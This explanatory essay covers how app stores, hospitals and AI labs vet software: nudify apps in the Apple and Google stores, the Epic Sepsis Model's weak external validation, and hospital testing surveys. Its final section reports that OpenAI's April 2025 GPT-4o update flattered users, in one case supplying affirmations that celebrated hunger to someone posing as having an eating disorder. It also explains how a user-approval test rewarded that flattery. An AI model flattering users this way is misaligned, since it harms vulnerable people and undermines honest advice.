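Reviewers also usually can't tell whether an app's claims are true. Instant Blood Pressure, a popular iPhone app in 2014 and 2015, claimed to measure blood pressure using only the phone. Timothy Plante and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested it on 85 adults in 2016 and found that it missed high blood pressure in nearly four in five of those who had it. A reviewer who tried the app would have seen a plausible reading, as described. An app that summarises doctors' visits could pass in the same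 way, because the reviewer would see a plausible summary and have no patient to compare it with.

### The security evidence in Epic v. Apple

Apple argued that it had to be the only distributor of iPhone apps to keep users safe. Epic replied that the phone's operating system, iOS, provided most of that protection however an app was installed.

James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist and Epic's expert, testified that app review adds "minimal additional security benefits" to those of the operating system, according to Courthouse News' *Apple Overstates Security Benefits of App Store Business Model, Expert Testifies*. He stressed *sandboxing*, which prevents each app from reaching other data or functions without permission. Sandboxing works the same way whether the app came from Apple's store or from a website. He also pointed to Macs, which accept software from anywhere and which Apple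 advertises as very secure.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted part of this. She described four defences against malicious software, three of which do not depend on the App Store: scanning for known malware, certificates that identify the developer, and sandboxing. But sandboxing relies on users to grant permissions, and they can be tricked into doing so. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, gave the example of a fake dating app that asks for access to a user's photos, then encrypts them and demands a ransom. The judge found this credible and noted that Epic had not explained how an operating system could prevent it. A human reviewer might prevent it by noticing that the app is fake.

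She therefore found that distributing apps only through Apple's store makes users safer from malicious software. She also found for Apple on privacy, fraud and offensive content, which were less disputed. Mickens had left scams out of his analysis and admitted that including them might change his opinion of human review.

Epic also quoted Eric Friedman, who led a fraud-engineering team at Apple and had described app review as "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gun fight". He also thought it was more like the woman who greets passengers with a garland at a Hawaiian airport than a drug-sniffing dog. The remarks are damaging, although someone who works on fraud sees many of the attackers who got through and fewer of those whom reviewers stopped. Gonzalez Rogers did not mention the remarks in her findings on security, but she agreed with Epic that the process was imperfect. She cited a former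 head of app review who had put its error rate at around 15% in 2015, which she called relatively small. At that rate, reviewers would make 15,000 wrong decisions in a week of 100,000 submissions. She did not say how many of the errors were bad apps approved and how many were good apps rejected.

Apple said that in 2020 it rejected or removed nearly a million problematic new apps and about as many updates, including more than 48,000 apps with hidden or undocumented features. It also reported removing about 95,000 apps for fraud, mostly because they had changed after approval. For 2024 it reported rejecting 1.9 million of 7.7 million submissions. Review presumably also deters some developers from submitting bad apps. Trystan Kosmynka, the head of app review, testified that his team caught the vast majority of problems and missed "a small fraction".

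These figures still do not show how far to trust an approved app. As Gonzalez Rogers observed of both sides' statistics, a rejection rate does not measure the error rate, because reviewers may approve or reject an app for good or bad reasons. She was equally unimpressed by Epic's examples of scams and school-shooting games in the store, because they were largely anecdotal and Epic had not compared the store with one that had no review. Neither side supplied a reliable figure for the share of approved apps that are unsafe, which is what a user would want to know.

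The judge also concluded that Apple could review apps without being their only distributor. Since 2024, European law has required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the European Union. Apple checks these stores' apps through a narrower process called *notarisation*, which looks for malware and other basic dangers but does not apply the App Store's content rules. In February 2025 one of these stores, AltStore PAL, described notarisation as Apple's approval when it advertised a pornography app. Apple, which had notarised the app, responded that "we certainly do not approve of this app".

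### What users believe about the check

Mylonas, Kastania and Gritzalis (2013) surveyed 458 smartphone users in Athens for *Delegate the smartphone user?* and found that about 76% believed apps from the official store were secure. Users also tended to disregard security when they chose and installed apps, and many had not enabled or added security controls on their phones. Mylonas and colleagues called this complacency and pointed out that stores often had no vetting in place, which means some of these users were relying on checks that had not been done.

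Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, commissioned discussion groups and interviews that give a better idea of users' reasoning. According to The Fonecast's *New Ofcom study shows that UK consumers believe apps are safer than* (2014), many participants assumed that official stores vetted apps actively and effectively. They thought apps were safer than a web browser, and few knew that an app could be malicious. The study cannot measure how common these beliefs are, but it shows that some people actively believed in the store's checks, while others may never have thought about the risk.

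Newer surveys tend to ask about other topics. For *A survey on smartphone user's security choices, awareness and education*, Breitinger, Tully-Doyle and Hassenfeldt questioned about 220 people online in 2018, mainly about habits such as locking their screens and using wireless networks. The participants were self-selected, and more than three-quarters were 30 or younger. Many who knew a fair amount about security still made poor choices, so ignorance of the risks may not fully explain careless downloading.

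According to Apple survey data in evidence at the Epic trial, between 50% and 62% of users in most of the countries surveyed called security and privacy an important part of their decision to buy an iPhone. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that users download apps "freely and without care" because they trust the environment. She counted this as a benefit to small developers, whose apps cautious users might otherwise avoid.

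The general pattern in the old studies probably still holds, but the 76% figure is a poor guide to 2026. It comes from one city, and from a time before most people had used an AI app or read about the failures described below. The question was also about security, and someone who believes an app will not steal their passwords may have no opinion on whether its medical advice is sound.

People can also trust a store while distrusting particular apps. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which 57% of app users had removed or refused an app because of concerns about their personal information. Furnell describes users who depend heavily on the store's checks because they worry about apps. They may rely on the store because they have no practical way to check an app themselves. None of these studies covers organisations, so they offer only indirect evidence about a hospital or bank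 that buys AI.

### "Nudify" apps in both stores

The clearest test of how the two stores check AI apps involves "nudify" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nude images. Apple and Google both prohibit them. In January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs on X, the Tech Transparency Project looked for other apps that could do the same. The project is part of Campaign for Accountability, which campaigns against corporate misconduct. Its researchers uploaded AI-generated pictures of fictional women and asked each app to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies.

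The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* reported 47 nudify apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. Since 38 were in both, there were 64 different apps. Two more investigations followed, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) in October.

| Month in 2026 | How TTP searched | Apps it counted | Removals reported |
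|---|---|---|---|
| January | Terms such as "nudify", plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google | 28 by Apple, 31 by Google |
| April | First ten results for each of seven terms | 18 of 46 at Apple, 20 of 49 at Google | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google |
| October | First 15 results for each of 14 terms, using accounts for a 13-year-old boy | 135 across both stores | Some by each company |

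The counts do not show a trend, because TTP changed its method each time. They also include some apps that would only put a woman in a bikini, and several developers objected to that. A lawyer for one of them, Reface, said Google had investigated the app after the January report and found that it complied with every policy.

TTP reported that the "nudify" apps had $3.9 billion in revenue, of which the stores take a share. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, wrote that the two companies had made that amount themselves. The figure covers everything the apps sold, and many of them are general photo and video editors.

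Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the Apple and Google stores by hand. Indicator's *most faceswap apps in the apple and google stores could be used* reported that 109 of them (70%) could produce nonconsensual nude images, and that another 16 refused only some of the attempts.

Apple told TTP that developers add such features after review, "a malicious tactic known as bait-and-switch". A network of apps that the magazine WIRED exposed in November fits that explanation. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026) summarises the findings. One app, Viefur, sold portraits of pets. After each download, the apps contacted a server, which determined whether they showed the harmless version or a hidden generator of sexual deepfakes. One apparent trigger for the generator was arriving through a particular advertisement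 on Facebook or Instagram. Apple's reviewers would not have arrived that way, so they would probably have seen only the harmless version. Apple removed 19 apps.

The explanation fits other cases less well. DreamFace, a video app with more than 10 million downloads, produced a video of a woman undressing after TTP typed a two-sentence request into the free version. Magic AI, another app, offered a template labelled "AI remove clothes", with before-and-after pictures, and TTP found Google advertising the app inside its store. The developers may have added these features after approval, but no secret trigger hid them from later checks. By April, DreamFace would no longer produce nudes. The stores could therefore have found much of what TTP found, and the developers could have fixed it.

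One developer had relied on a check further up the supply chain. Masaki Matsushita's app, Uncensored AI, sent users' requests to Grok, and when TTP tested the app, it undressed the person in the test picture. Matsushita told TTP that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", and tightened the settings.

Mickens's argument about the operating system does not help with nudify apps. A nudify app takes a photograph the user chose to give it and returns the picture the user requested. The person it harms may not be the phone's owner, and the app does not need to break out of its sandbox or steal anything, so only a check on what the app is for would catch it.

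Parents had less protection than they might have thought. Both stores base age ratings on developers' own reports, so a rating may involve no independent judgement. Megan Garcia alleged the same weakness in her case against Character.AI. DreamFace was rated 13 and over in Google's store and 9 and over in Apple's. TTP set up one account in each store with parental controls that allowed only apps rated suitable for a 13-year-old and required a parent to approve each download. Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps From Apple and Google* (2026) reported that the Apple account still obtained 24 of the apps and the Google account 51. A parent asked to approve one of these would have seen that it was rated suitable for a 13-year-old.

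Both companies acted after outsiders named specific apps. Google said that it investigates violations when it detects them or receives a report, and that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets its ratings. Three days after TTP asked for comment on its October findings, Apple announced an explicit ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tighter rules on hidden features. It is harder to establish how many such apps the stores catch without help. Ossoff (2026), a US senator, asked Apple in April how many it had identified through its own processes and how many people it employs to look for them. The answers would be better evidence of the value of Apple's approval than its total number of rejections is.

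### Whether a store is liable for what it approved

In the United States, a store can usually check an app without becoming liable for its content. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. Congress was reacting to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court held an online service responsible for a user's post partly because the service moderated its message boards. That rule would have exposed companies to liability for checking content. Section 230 removed that risk, but it also removed much of the legal pressure to check well.

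In *Ginsberg v. Google* (2022), Marc Ginsberg, a former American ambassador, argued that Google's policies required it to remove the messaging app Telegram from its store because extremists used it. A federal court in California held that Section 230 barred the claims. Under this ruling, a store is not liable merely because it fails to enforce its published rules.

Hadona Diep sued Apple after downloading a fake wallet app from its store and losing cryptocurrency. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Apple from claims over distributing the app, but not from consumer-protection claims about Apple's own statements on the store and its review process. The court did not rule that those statements were misleading, but its reasoning gives users a possible claim when a store has encouraged them to treat a listing as a sign of safety. Apple told TTP in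 October 2026 that it had designed the store "to be a safe and trusted place".

Payments may be another exception. In 2022, Judge Edward Davila held that Section 230 protected Apple and Google when they offered casino-style games, but not when they processed payments for allegedly illegal virtual chips. Many nudify apps sell subscriptions or credits through the same payment systems. The law on promotion is less settled. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated a platform's algorithmic recommendations as its own speech, which Section 230 does not protect, while courts in California have generally protected recommendations. TTP found that both stores advertised nudify apps and suggested search terms that led to more of them.

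Public officials have begun to challenge Apple and Google over the apps they distribute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group unrelated to Epic Games, reported that a coalition of 55 organisations had asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies (EPIC, 2026). *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters in July demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google five. Apple soon removed several, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026).

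Such letters may have legal force even if no lawsuit follows. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a business that keeps providing services to a deepfake-pornography operation for 30 days after receiving evidence of it can be presumed to be helping knowingly. A store could respond that Section 230 overrides the state law, but it would have a harder time claiming that it did not know what the app did.

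## The Epic Sepsis Model and how hospitals test purchased AI

Hospitals can check the AI they install far better than phone users can, because they have years of records on how their own patients fared. Yet hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers had published a thorough test of it. The model warns of sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection, and comes from Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software.

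### A warning system inside the records software

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but signs such as a fever and a racing heart can have many other causes. The Epic Sepsis Model uses entries in a patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a score reaches it.

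Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk of sepsis, a method called logistic regression. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Epic's customers could adopt the model easily because they already had the software that ran it. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* put Epic's share at 56% of American hospitals and health systems in 2021. Federal agencies judge hospitals partly on sepsis, which gave managers a reason to want a warning system. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2021 that Epic had also given some customers financial incentives to adopt its algorithms. These reasons would have applied whether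 or not managers took the model's availability as a sign that it was safe.

The FDA had not reviewed the model, so hospitals had only Epic's own claims about it, without even the limited assurance that clearance provides. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) quotes WIRED as reporting that Epic told customers the model was highly accurate, although no one had independently validated it.

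### What the Michigan researchers found

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, had a licence for the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared its scores with what happened to 27,697 Michigan patients over 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or about 7%. The model's *area under the curve* (AUC) was 0.63, whereas Epic's information sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83.

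The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. Pick one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, both at random. The AUC is the chance that the model gave the first patient the higher score, counting a tie as half:

AUC = P(septic patient scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how often a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The Epic Sepsis Model scored 0.63 when it was tested at Michigan, which means it ranked such pairs in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

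However, staff respond to alerts and never see the ranking. Wong and colleagues used a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended. Of every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 66 involved sepsis. The model gave an alert in 22 of those and missed the other 44, so its *sensitivity*, the share of cases it caught, was 33%. It also gave 159 false alarms. The same number of alerts for randomly chosen patients would have caught about 12 cases.

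Doctors had already recognised many of the 22. Only about 5 involved a patient who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check roughly 38 patients with alerts to find one whom the model could have helped to get them in time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and whether staff begin to ignore the alerts, a problem known as *alert fatigue*.

Several reports misstated the main result. MedCity News (2021) and Tech Brew (2021) both wrote that the model was correct 63% of the time. At the threshold Wong and colleagues used, it classified about 80% of hospitalisations correctly, because most patients had no sepsis and set off no alert. A system that never gave an alert would have been right 93% of the time but useless. A hospital manager who asks a vendor only about a model's accuracy could therefore get a high, truthful number and still learn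 almost nothing about whether the model helps.

### Why Epic's figure was so much higher

According to the University of Michigan, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of the federal agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh objected that Epic had in effect trained its model to predict when doctors would notice sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

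The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's risk score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. This is a serious flaw in an early warning system. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) described a later study in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment started. Its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

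Epic replied publicly that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would have given attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said that the researchers had skipped the tuning required before real use, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients (the 5 in 1,000 above) who might otherwise have been missed.

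A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 44 cases in every 1,000. The choice of threshold does not explain the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. The first version's weights were fixed, so tuning it largely meant choosing a threshold, which could not have raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.76.

Epic's reply also shows how the company and the hospitals relied on each other. According to Jercich, Epic said that each health system needed to set its own thresholds, and that analysis and tuning had to come before deployment. A hospital that switched the model on because Epic had tested it was relying on a vendor that expected more work to be done first. Epic's figures may have been correct for the outcome it measured, but they didn't show how many patients the model would flag before staff noticed anything, which is what a hospital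 would want to know.

### Other hospitals and a second version

The model's performance varies between hospitals, so Michigan's result may not hold elsewhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill. The researchers suggested that the model might be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases. If so, even a proper test at a large teaching hospital could mislead a nearby community hospital about how well the model would work there.

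A model's performance can also change after a hospital has done its own test. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, reports that sepsis alerts jumped when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled elective surgery. The hospitals were using the same model on a different patient population.

Some evidence also favours the model. Epic (2021) publicised an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. At another hospital, Cull and colleagues (2023) measured an AUC of 0.83 when they defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, and the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that this before-and-after comparison was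 prone to bias, because staff who are looking for sepsis find milder cases, which makes the death rate look better. Still, a mediocre alarm can do some good if it makes staff act sooner, and the AUC alone cannot rule that out.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and uses Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Each hospital can train it on its own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems while the old version ran silently. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site. This time, the results supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

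The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the new version caught 60% of the cases it could score. Converted to counts per 1,000 encounters, the results look like this:

| Site and version | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, first version (2018–19) | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 |
| Michigan, second version | 41 | 25 | 16 | about 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University, second version | 64 | 38 | 26 | about 110 |
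| Emory Healthcare, second version | 35 | 21 | 14 | about 60 |
| MetroHealth, second version | 18 | 11 | 7 | about 40 |

The first row is only roughly comparable with the others because it uses a different definition of sepsis and covers only patients admitted to hospital. The second version's rows also leave out patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises that the scores are unreliable then. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting those cases, the model caught about 42% of the total, although it could hardly have given an early warning for people who were septic almost on arrival.

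The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more false alarms or miss far more patients than it expected. All four health systems had trained the model on their own records before using it, so their results do not show how it performs without that training.

In 2026 researchers from Northwell Health combined 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the average AUC for the sepsis model as 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied, correctly, that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, and said it already advised customers to validate locally. But in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results came out, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations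 with 731 hospitals used the second, according to Wong and colleagues' 2026 study.

### A local evaluation in practice

Mass General Brigham, a large health system in the north-eastern United States, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues first matched the model's inputs to the health system's own data and trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient at nine hospitals, but the software stored the scores without showing them to anyone. This kind of *silent test* exposes nobody to a bad alert and prevents doctors from distorting the results by changing their behaviour in response to the scores.

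The researchers then checked 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. The number of cases varied even more, from 2,366 under the Medicare definition to 5,832 under Sepsis-3. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged about a fifth of all encounters and caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, typically 3.4 hours ahead. Staff would have had to evaluate nearly nine patients to find one with sepsis.

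Results also depend on whether an evaluation counts patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies count each patient once. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues also counted each score separately, and by that measure the second version's AUC at Michigan fell from 0.82 to 0.72. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure. The higher one shows how well the model eventually identifies the right patients, while the lower one is closer to what a nurse needs to know about the score currently on the screen.

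Mass General Brigham could do all this because it employs people who can query its data warehouse and analyse the results. A rural hospital with 25 beds would struggle to hire even one such person, and it would see so few sepsis cases in five months that its figures would be unreliable.

### How many hospitals test

Two sets of figures on local evaluation seem to conflict. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), cited in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. A brief from ONC, the federal office that coordinates health information technology, gives 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias in 2024.

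Both come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. The main difference is how many of its models a hospital had to test in order to count. ONC splits the answers as follows:

| Check on local data | Most or all models, 2023 | Some or few, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | Some or few, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 17% | 71% | 11% |
| Bias | 44% | 29% | 57% | 17% |
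| Monitoring after deployment | not asked | not asked | 58% | 20% |

The figures from Nong and colleagues match the first column almost exactly, so they describe hospitals that tested most or all of their models in 2023. The federal totals also include hospitals that tested only some of their models, and they are a year newer. The remaining gap between 61% and 63% probably reflects different handling of incomplete answers. The share of hospitals that did any testing barely changed between the two years, but those that tested covered more of their models.

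The stricter count is more useful to a patient because the 82% would include a hospital that tested its billing model but not its sepsis model.

The survey went to chief executives, who were to pass it to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology. Even so, 15% of respondents in 2024 did not know whether their hospital tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it tested them for bias. Only about 3% said it did no accuracy testing. The 82% figure for accuracy testing is therefore best read as the share of hospitals where a well-placed person believes some testing happens.

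The survey also did not ask how thorough the tests were, so hospitals that answered "yes" may have done very different amounts of work. A hospital could answer "yes" even if the test used data from elsewhere in its health system. This matters because the model performed differently across the hospitals in the nine-hospital study, even though they all belonged to one network. About half of the invited hospitals did not reply. ONC weighted the answers to account for differences in size, ownership and location, but it could not correct for any tendency of careful hospitals to reply more often.

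### Generative AI and the records vendor

In the same survey, 31.5% of hospitals reported using a language model built into their records software in 2024, for instance to draft replies to patients or write up visits. Another 24.7% planned to do so within a year (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*).

Among hospitals that used Epic as their records vendor, 49% already used generative AI, compared with 16% of Oracle's customers and 14% of Meditech's. After adjusting for size, finances, experience with predictive AI and other characteristics, Everson and colleagues found that Epic hospitals were still 22 percentage points more likely than Oracle hospitals to be using generative AI or planning to within a year. They suggest that adoption may depend more on the vendor and money than on a hospital's capacity to evaluate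 what it adopts.

Hospitals that tested most of their predictive models for accuracy were more likely to use generative AI than other hospitals (47% versus 28%). But among hospitals that used it or planned to soon, those that did all three checks in the table above were 12 percentage points less likely to have started than those that did only one. Hospitals that did none were also less likely to have started than those that did one. Everson and colleagues think the hospitals still waiting may include some with little experience of AI and others that want more proof first.

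By the survey's figures, about 23% of the hospitals that used both predictive and language models did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models. These hospitals may have tested a few models, or their respondents may not have known about the testing. The survey had no question about whether anyone had tested the language models, and because it took place at a single point in time, it cannot establish causation. Hospitals can only switch on features their vendor offers, so the vendor effect may simply mean that Epic had more features ready.

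### Trust, staff and access

There is some direct evidence that clinicians trusted the sepsis model more than it deserved. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute said in its summary of the 2021 study that the model was less effective than doctors at Michigan Medicine had originally thought. But those doctors had more to go on than the model being for sale, because Epic had published an AUC. A hospital that trusted that figure was relying on an explicit claim about performance. This mistake is related to implicit certification but has a different remedy. Better information from the vendor would help a hospital that reads it, but not one that only checks whether a feature is available.

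ONC found that customers of the leading records vendor, which is Epic, were more likely than other hospitals to report local tests of accuracy and bias. If trust in the vendor replaced testing, they might be expected to test less. Epic's customers also tend to be larger and richer, so the comparison doesn't rule out trust as a cause, but it does suggest that something else prevents many hospitals from testing.

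Lack of staff is a better-supported explanation for not testing. In ONC's data, small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test, and *Moving beyond the benchmarks* draws the same contrast between well-resourced health systems and hospitals that serve poorer areas. In a small 2026 survey, only 11 of 25 respondents had somewhere to test third-party AI. With so few responses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds, but even at the upper figure, many organisations would have nowhere to do the testing that vendors tell them to do.

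Lack of access explains little in the case of the sepsis model. Epic told TechTarget that customers could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy data (*Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*). Outside researchers could not, and Wong and colleagues criticised the model's opacity in 2021. A hospital can test the model without the formula, using the scores and its own record of which patients became septic. Access is a bigger obstacle with a language model that a third company runs on its own servers and can change without notice.

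The slow move away from the first version also suggests that trust in Epic was not the whole explanation. Organisations that had relied only on Epic's assurances had good reason to test or replace the model after 2021, and Epic offered a better one from 2022. Yet more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in 2025. Some may have tested it and found it worked well enough for their patients. Others may have lacked the staff to train the new version, or never got round to it.

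Hospitals do not always use AI features as soon as they become available. Diaz (2026) reports in *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* that a hospital in Savannah, Georgia, held back 50 features that Epic had made available, and planned to introduce them gradually with clinical oversight. One case is little evidence about other hospitals, but 50 features is a lot to test. Running a silent test as long as Mass General Brigham's on each feature, one at a time, would take more than 20 years. Hospitals will have to choose which features to test thoroughly, and Singh has argued that Epic's should get more scrutiny because the company both develops models and controls the platform on which rivals' models run.

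### When several bodies are accountable

In ONC's 2024 figures, 74% of hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. More than half named at least three, and a quarter named four. The most common were a committee or task force for predictive AI (66%) and department heads (60%). Information technology staff were the least common, at 41%.

ONC likens this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence. When this works in banks, it is because each line has its own job and the auditors check the other two. Similarly, for a sepsis model, an information technology team could confirm that the inputs arrive correctly, a clinical committee could compare alerts with outcomes, and an executive could have the power to switch the model off.

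Without such a division of labour, more review bodies can mean less scrutiny. Suppose a single committee has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous fault. Three committees that work independently and just as hard would catch it about 88% of the time. If each one relaxes because the other two exist, and its chance falls to 20%, together they catch it about 49% of the time, which is no better than the single committee and takes three times as many meetings. These figures are invented, but Widder and Nafus found a similar reliance on others among AI engineers.

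A useful study would compare hospitals that name several accountable bodies with otherwise similar hospitals that name one, to see which test more of their models and which switch off more bad ones. One discouraging clue from the survey is that at roughly one hospital in eight, somebody was accountable for evaluating the models, but the respondent did not know whether anyone tested them for accuracy. This estimate follows from the 15% of respondents who did not know about accuracy testing and the only 3% of hospitals that named no accountable body.

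## What AI labs check before release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the restricted releases of 2026

Epic could say what its sepsis model was for, but a lab that sells a general-purpose language model cannot foresee most of the ways customers will use it, so it has to choose which dangers to test for. OpenAI has described one bad choice in unusual detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people in ways that could harm them.

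### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

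The updated model complimented users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites Bloomberg's example of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT supplied them. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

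OpenAI published two accounts of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains and reviews its updates. The software developer Willison (2025) found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

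Late in training, the model writes answers to prompts, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Neumann and Singh expect this kind of problem when components from several firms interact, but it can evidently arise inside one firm too.

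### What the tests measured

OpenAI put the update through most of its usual checks:

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
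| Expert spot checks | How the model seemed to experienced staff who talked with it at length | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made this work part of its release process. It did test for invented facts and deception, but it used the results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

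The expert testers did not name the problem either, and some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. Managers therefore had to weigh good test results against vague concerns, and they released the update because the people who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

A company that stopped every update because a few testers felt uneasy would release very little, and most of the updates it stopped would probably have been fine. Relying on the A/B test was the weaker part of OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to decide whether the training had worked, so a model that flattered users should do well on the test for that reason.

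The effect on a buyer's estimate can even be negative. Suppose that 80% of a lab's candidate updates are free of serious flattery, and that the lab releases 60% of those. Suppose that it releases 75% of the flattering ones, since users rate them more highly. Then:

P(not flattering | released) = (0.80 × 0.60) / (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.75) = 0.48 / 0.63 ≈ 0.76

On these invented numbers, the buyer should be slightly less confident after the release than before it, though OpenAI's other checks may have had the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the vendor had never tested the clinic's use, so the clinic at worst learned nothing from the release. A test that rewards the fault is worse than no test, because faulty models are more likely to pass it.

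OpenAI also misjudged how people were using ChatGPT. It said many had begun to ask for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A developer that can miss such a common use of its own app will probably know even less about how a clinic uses its model through another company's software.

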